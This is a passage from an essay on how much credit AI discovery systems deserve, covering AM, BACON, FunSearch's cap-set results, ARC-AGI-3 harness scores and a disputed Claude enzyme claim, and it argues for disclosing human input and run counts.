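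Rowe and Partridge summarise the specific objections. Lenat had described a tidy system in which each rule belonged to the slot it dealt with, but many rules seemed to be lumped together in large pieces of code. Some rules contained special-purpose code that Lenat had not described, and some of AM's most interesting results depended on it. A user who renamed a concept also raised its worth, which made AM more likely to work on it next.

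The untidy code matters for judging whether Lenat's theory explains AM's success, but it has little bearing on whether AM or Lenat found the primes. The undescribed rules matter much more to that second question. If Lenat wrote one of them to produce a particular rediscovery, he put that answer in almost as directly as Dawkins typed in a line of *Hamlet*. Rowe and Partridge say it is easy to conjecture that he did, but this is only a suspicion.

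Renaming could unintentionally give AM a lot of help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AM has ten equally promising concepts at each of four stages, and only one of the ten leads towards primes. AM would then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of following the right path by luck. A user who knows number theory will recognise the right concept each time and name it, which raises its worth and keeps AM on the path. This could add up to 13.3 bits of active information, even though the user never mentions primes. AM's own heuristics also raised and lowered worths, so the true figure could be much smaller. Someone could estimate it by rerunning AM with a user who names concepts at random.

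Ritchie and Hanna argued, as Rowe and Partridge put it, that Lenat had not written the program he described. They did not argue that such a program was impossible.

### What the names added

Ken Haase, who partly rebuilt AM at MIT, reports in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM used the Canonize rule only once, for the step to numbers. The rule could detect only a few simple, predefined kinds of similarity between lists, and it could do nothing further with the collections of Ts it produced. In Haase's view, the program had made a special kind of collection, and Lenat connected it with counting by naming it "Numbers".

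This criticism seems a little harsh. AM's addition gave the right totals whatever anyone called it, and AM built multiplication and divisors on top of it. But Haase is right that "AM discovered numbers" describes Lenat's interpretation as well as the output.

The reading matters more for Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. *Results* reports that AM considered all the ways of writing an even number as a sum, found that some of them always used only primes, and recorded this as a conjecture, which the user renamed "Goldbach's conjecture". But the chapter defines the operation so that a sum can have any number of terms, which makes the conjecture trivial, because every even number is a sum of 2s (8 = 2 + 2 + 2 + 2). A footnote on a related operation mentions sums of two primes, so AM may have used a restriction that the short summary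 leaves out. If it didn't, the user gave a trivial statement the name of a famous open problem.

AM also made mistakes, such as conjecturing from only a few examples that a product is a perfect square only if all the numbers multiplied are perfect squares. This is false, since 2 × 8 = 16. Lenat lists this error and says it did no harm. Including it was good practice, because a list of only the conjectures that mathematicians recognise would make AM look much more discerning than it was.

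### A language close to the mathematics

Lenat wanted to explain why AM did well at first and then ran out of interesting things to do. He initially blamed the heuristics, which worked for general concepts such as sets but not for numbers. He therefore let AM modify its own heuristics the same way it modified mathematical concepts. According to Rowe and Partridge, this produced a vast number of useless heuristics.

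Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, published in the same 1984 journal issue as Ritchie and Hanna's article, gives a different explanation, centred on representation. AM stored its mathematical concepts as short programs in Lisp, a language with close ties to elementary mathematics. A small change to one of these programs usually produced another meaningful concept. For example, deleting one condition turned "equal" into "same size". A heuristic, however, took many lines of Lisp, and a small change to it usually produced nonsense.

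On this account, part of the credit for "same size" belongs to Lenat's choice of language, which nobody had thought of as a hint. He had not typed in the concept, but in that language a small change to the definition of "equal" could produce it. This also explains how AM could surprise him and still be hard to extend to other subjects.

Eurisko, Lenat's next program, gives the explanation some support. It stored heuristics in many small slots so that small changes to them made sense. It worked in several fields, though best with a user who weeded out obviously bad heuristics. In mathematics it got no further than AM. Lenat thought this was because elementary number theory was already too well explored, while Rowe and Partridge think the heuristics were still inadequate. They are also less impressed than Lenat was by the fit between Lisp and mathematics. In their view, AM "was playing in the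 dark with bits of lisp code" and was lucky. They think a better program would change concepts for mathematical reasons.

BACON, another program of the period, relied on data that people had prepared. Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues used it to rediscover Kepler's third law, that the cube of a planet's distance from the Sun divided by the square of its orbital period is the same for every planet. BACON divided two quantities if they rose together, multiplied them if one rose as the other fell, and repeated this with the results until one was constant. David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy* (1992) that BACON received only distances and periods, whereas Kepler had to work out which quantities mattered. Simon and his colleagues had presented BACON as a model of only one part of science, finding laws in data,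 and not of everything Kepler did. A 1990 experiment by Yulin Qin and Simon gave evidence that this part is hard in itself. Students saw the two columns of numbers without being told what they stood for, and only 4 of 14 found the law. The experiment also supports the critics' objection, because those four found in a laboratory session a law that had taken Kepler years.

### FunSearch and the cap-set problem

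The division of work is easier to follow in FunSearch, a system that Google DeepMind published in December 2023. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe giving it several problems, including one about cap sets, which are related to the card game Set. Each of the game's 81 cards has four properties, such as colour and shape, with three possible values each. Three cards form a "set" if, for every property, they are all the same or all different. The largest collection that contains no set has 20 cards.

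Mathematicians ask the same question for any number of properties, which they call dimensions. With eight dimensions there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible cards, or vectors. A collection without a set is called a cap set, and the largest one known in eight dimensions before FunSearch had 496 vectors.

The researchers wrote a short program that goes through the vectors in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a set with two that are already there. They left one function open, the one that assigns the priorities, and started with a version that gives every vector a priority of zero. FunSearch improves this function in a loop:

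1. It picks two of the better functions found so far and shows them to a language model in order of score.
2. The model writes a new function meant to continue the series.
3. An evaluator runs the complete program with the new function and measures the size of the resulting cap set.
4. FunSearch discards functions that crash, take too long or give an invalid answer, and stores the others with their scores.

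A full search goes through about a million functions. Several groups of functions evolve separately, and FunSearch periodically replaces the weaker groups with copies from the stronger ones. The language model was trained on human-written code but had no special training on cap sets.

In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors, 16 more than the previous record. Anyone can check this by confirming, for each of the 130,816 pairs of vectors, that the one vector that would complete a forbidden triple is not in the collection, so the result cannot be due to an error in the evaluator. The specification did not contain the 512 vectors, and nobody knew them beforehand. In dimensions three to seven, FunSearch only matched the best known sizes.

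### A symmetry that people noticed

Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap sets grow as the number of dimensions increases. When *n* is large, the largest cap set in *n* dimensions has roughly *Cⁿ* vectors, where *C* is the growth rate. The 512 vectors only show that *C* is at least 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, and mathematicians already knew it was at least 2.2180.

To improve that figure, the researchers searched for admissible sets, collections of vectors that people know how to combine into very large cap sets. FunSearch found one with vectors of length 12 that raised the bound to 2.2184. When the researchers read the program that had built it, they noticed that the 12 positions fell into four groups of three, and that rotating the three entries within any group left the collection unchanged.

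Nobody had asked for this symmetry, but the researchers then restricted later FunSearch runs to collections that had it. This made longer vectors manageable. There are 3²⁴, or about 282 billion, vectors of length 24, but only about 214 million if rotated versions count as one. The search found an admissible set of 237,984 vectors of this length, which raised the bound to 2.2202. Over 1,000 dimensions, this small increase multiplies the size of the cap set by nearly three.

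| Step | Who or what contributed |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem and linking admissible sets to the growth rate | People |
| Writing the evaluator and the program with one function missing | People |
| Proposing new functions | The language model, using what it learned from human code |
| Finding the cap set of 512 vectors | The search |
| Building a symmetrical admissible set of length 12 | The search |
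| Noticing the symmetry and requiring it in later searches | People |
| Finding 237,984 vectors with that symmetry | The search, in a space that people had narrowed |

About four fifths of the improvement in the bound came after people had noticed the symmetry, when the bound rose from 2.2184 to 2.2202. That share doesn't measure how much people contributed, because the later searches also used longer vectors, and the symmetry came from a program that FunSearch wrote. The final result needed both FunSearch's program and the people who read it. "AI improved the bound to 2.2202" leaves out the step in which people read the code, while "people used a computer to improve the bound" leaves out that FunSearch found the symmetry first.

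FunSearch made this step possible because it evolves programs. The researchers might have found the symmetry from a list of 792 vectors alone, but a short program is much easier to read.

### Two scores for one model

A person can also change a result without altering the model or the task. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive, game-like environments without instructions, so a player has to work out the goal. To play them, a language model needs software called a harness, which shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of the earlier play the model can still see.

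In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model can see of its earlier work. Both scores date from the same day, so the 37.2-point difference isn't progress over time.

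OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing Astra with other models, and it is clearly right for that purpose. The 99.9% figure shows what the model and OpenAI's software can do together. The model contributed to that result, because a harness cannot play anything without one, and a weaker model with the same harness might have scored very little. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, therefore goes too far.

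We can't tell from the two scores how much credit the harness deserves in general. Suppose a second model scored 30% with the Standard harness and 90% with one adapted to it. Managing old information would then seem to be the main obstacle for both models. If the second model instead scored 30% and 32%, Astra would seem unusually good at using an adapted harness. Reporting every model's scores with both the Standard harness and an adapted one would distinguish these cases.

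### What Claude received about the enzyme

In the same month, Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A New York Times article, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

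Both statements can be true, because "helped discover" is compatible with four years of earlier work by other people, whereas "discovered on its own" would not be. How much Claude contributed depends on what the group shared. If the findings already contained the main conclusion, Claude could have repeated it in other words. If they contained measurements that nobody had yet explained, and Claude explained them, it would have made a real contribution with prepared data, more like BACON's with the planets. Claude might also have contributed a different part of the result, such as a suggestion for an experiment.

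The transcript would settle much of this, because readers could check whether each element of the published result appeared first in the group's messages or in Claude's replies. They could also give the same model the question without the group's findings. The findings were probably essential if the model never reached the same conclusion, and probably not if it did so several times with no other access to them.

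### One run in a hundred

Even after all the runs have finished, people can change what readers conclude by choosing which runs to report. Suppose a striking behaviour arises by chance in 1 run out of 100. The probability that none of *n* runs has it is 0.99ⁿ, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Number of runs | Chance that at least one has the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
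| 50 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.87 |
| 500 | 0.99 |

A team that does 200 runs will probably see the behaviour and can truthfully publish a video of it. A reader who doesn't know about the other runs may think the system usually behaves this way, because the video would look the same if the team had done only one run.

The cap set of 512 vectors is equally valid however many attempts it took to find, but the number of attempts is essential to anyone who wants to know how reliable FunSearch is or what a similar result would cost. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that only 4 of 140 experiments found the cap set, a success rate of about 3%. At that rate, a team that ran only 20 experiments would have had a 44% chance of finding it.

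Selecting the best result is more misleading when scores vary by luck. If a robot's scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and all the variation is luck, the best of 200 trials will score about 77 on average, but the robot will still average 50 in new trials. Researchers can avoid this error by choosing the best candidate in one set of trials and reporting its score from a new set.

Lenat was candid about selecting what he reported. *Results* describes its task list as a better-than-average run and, in a footnote, as "perhaps the best overall run". He adds that he left out some of the more boring tasks, and that AM made its few best discoveries in other runs. A reader who combines the published run with those discoveries will therefore imagine a program better than any single run of AM. He doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't judge how unusual the published one was.

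### What collections of anecdotes can prove

Many of the best-known surprises come from two collections of anecdotes, whose compilers also had to choose what to include. For the 2018 collection, Lehman and colleagues sent a call to mailing lists on digital evolution, received 90 submissions and picked 32 as "greatest hits". The 2026 sequel by Dharna and colleagues contains 26 anecdotes. The scientists involved newly wrote down 16 of them, and the rest come from published papers and public interviews.

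These collections are good evidence that surprises occur. One true case is enough to refute the view that a program can only return what its authors expected, and the collections contain dozens from many separate groups. The 2018 anecdotes come from more than 50 researchers, and the 2026 anecdotes from more than 100. Dharna and colleagues mostly left out tests designed to find out whether a system would misbehave, so in most of their cases the researchers were trying to do something else when the surprise occurred.

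The collections can't show how often surprises occur. Lehman and colleagues write that the variety of their anecdotes highlights how common such results are, and Dharna and colleagues call unexpected behaviour commonplace in modern AI. Both may be right, but calculating a frequency requires counting all the runs, including those that went as planned. If the people who received the 2018 call had done 9,000 experiments between them, 90 surprises would be 1% of the total, compared with 0.01% if they had done 900,000. The editors chose 32 of the 90, but that 36% measures only how selective they were.

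The count of surprises is also uncertain, and probably too low. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers tend to treat a surprise as a nuisance and fix the bug without publishing what happened. Others must have missed the call for submissions or forgotten the details. On the other hand, everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author of the 2018 paper. This gave people a reason to send their best story, but it also meant that those who knew the facts could check them. Hindsight bias and years of retelling may have led people to exaggerate some of the stories.

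Anecdote counts also don't show which categories are more common. If reward exploits happened ten times as often as simulator exploits but made duller stories, the editors could easily end up with the same number of each. To measure frequency, researchers would have to choose a group of experiments before knowing the results, agree on what counts as a surprise, and follow every experiment to the end. Lenski and colleagues' finding that 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU is a frequency in this sense, but EQU was a function that people had asked for.

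### What to disclose

Most of these disputes would have been shorter if the reports had contained a few more facts.

| Fact to disclose | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Everything people told or gave the system during the run, in order | How much did AM's user steer it, and what did Claude know about the enzyme? |
| The original output next to people's interpretation of it | Did AM's conjecture concern two primes or any number of them? |
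| Changes between one search and the next, and what prompted them | Who noticed the symmetry in FunSearch's programs? |
| The supporting software, with a score under a common version | How does GPT-6 Astra compare with other models? |
| The number of runs started, including abandoned ones, and the rule for choosing which to publish | Is the behaviour typical or one in 200? |
| What the researchers expected, written down beforehand | Did the result really surprise them? |

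Stating the number of runs takes one sentence, and software can automatically record every message and change of settings. The record has to include test runs and false starts, because people often learn from them what to change. A rule for choosing runs is worth little if somebody wrote it after seeing the results.

A complete log can run to millions of lines, and few readers will go through it. Researchers should therefore also rerun the search, where feasible, with the human help removed instead of the reward. In a rerun of AM, the user would supply no names or methods, and in a rerun of FunSearch, the program would search for the longer vectors without the symmetry.

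A company may be unable to publish some records, for example because they contain another laboratory's unpublished findings. An outside reviewer could then read them in confidence and report which parts of the result people supplied. If nobody outside the company can check, readers have only the company's word that the system found the result by itself.
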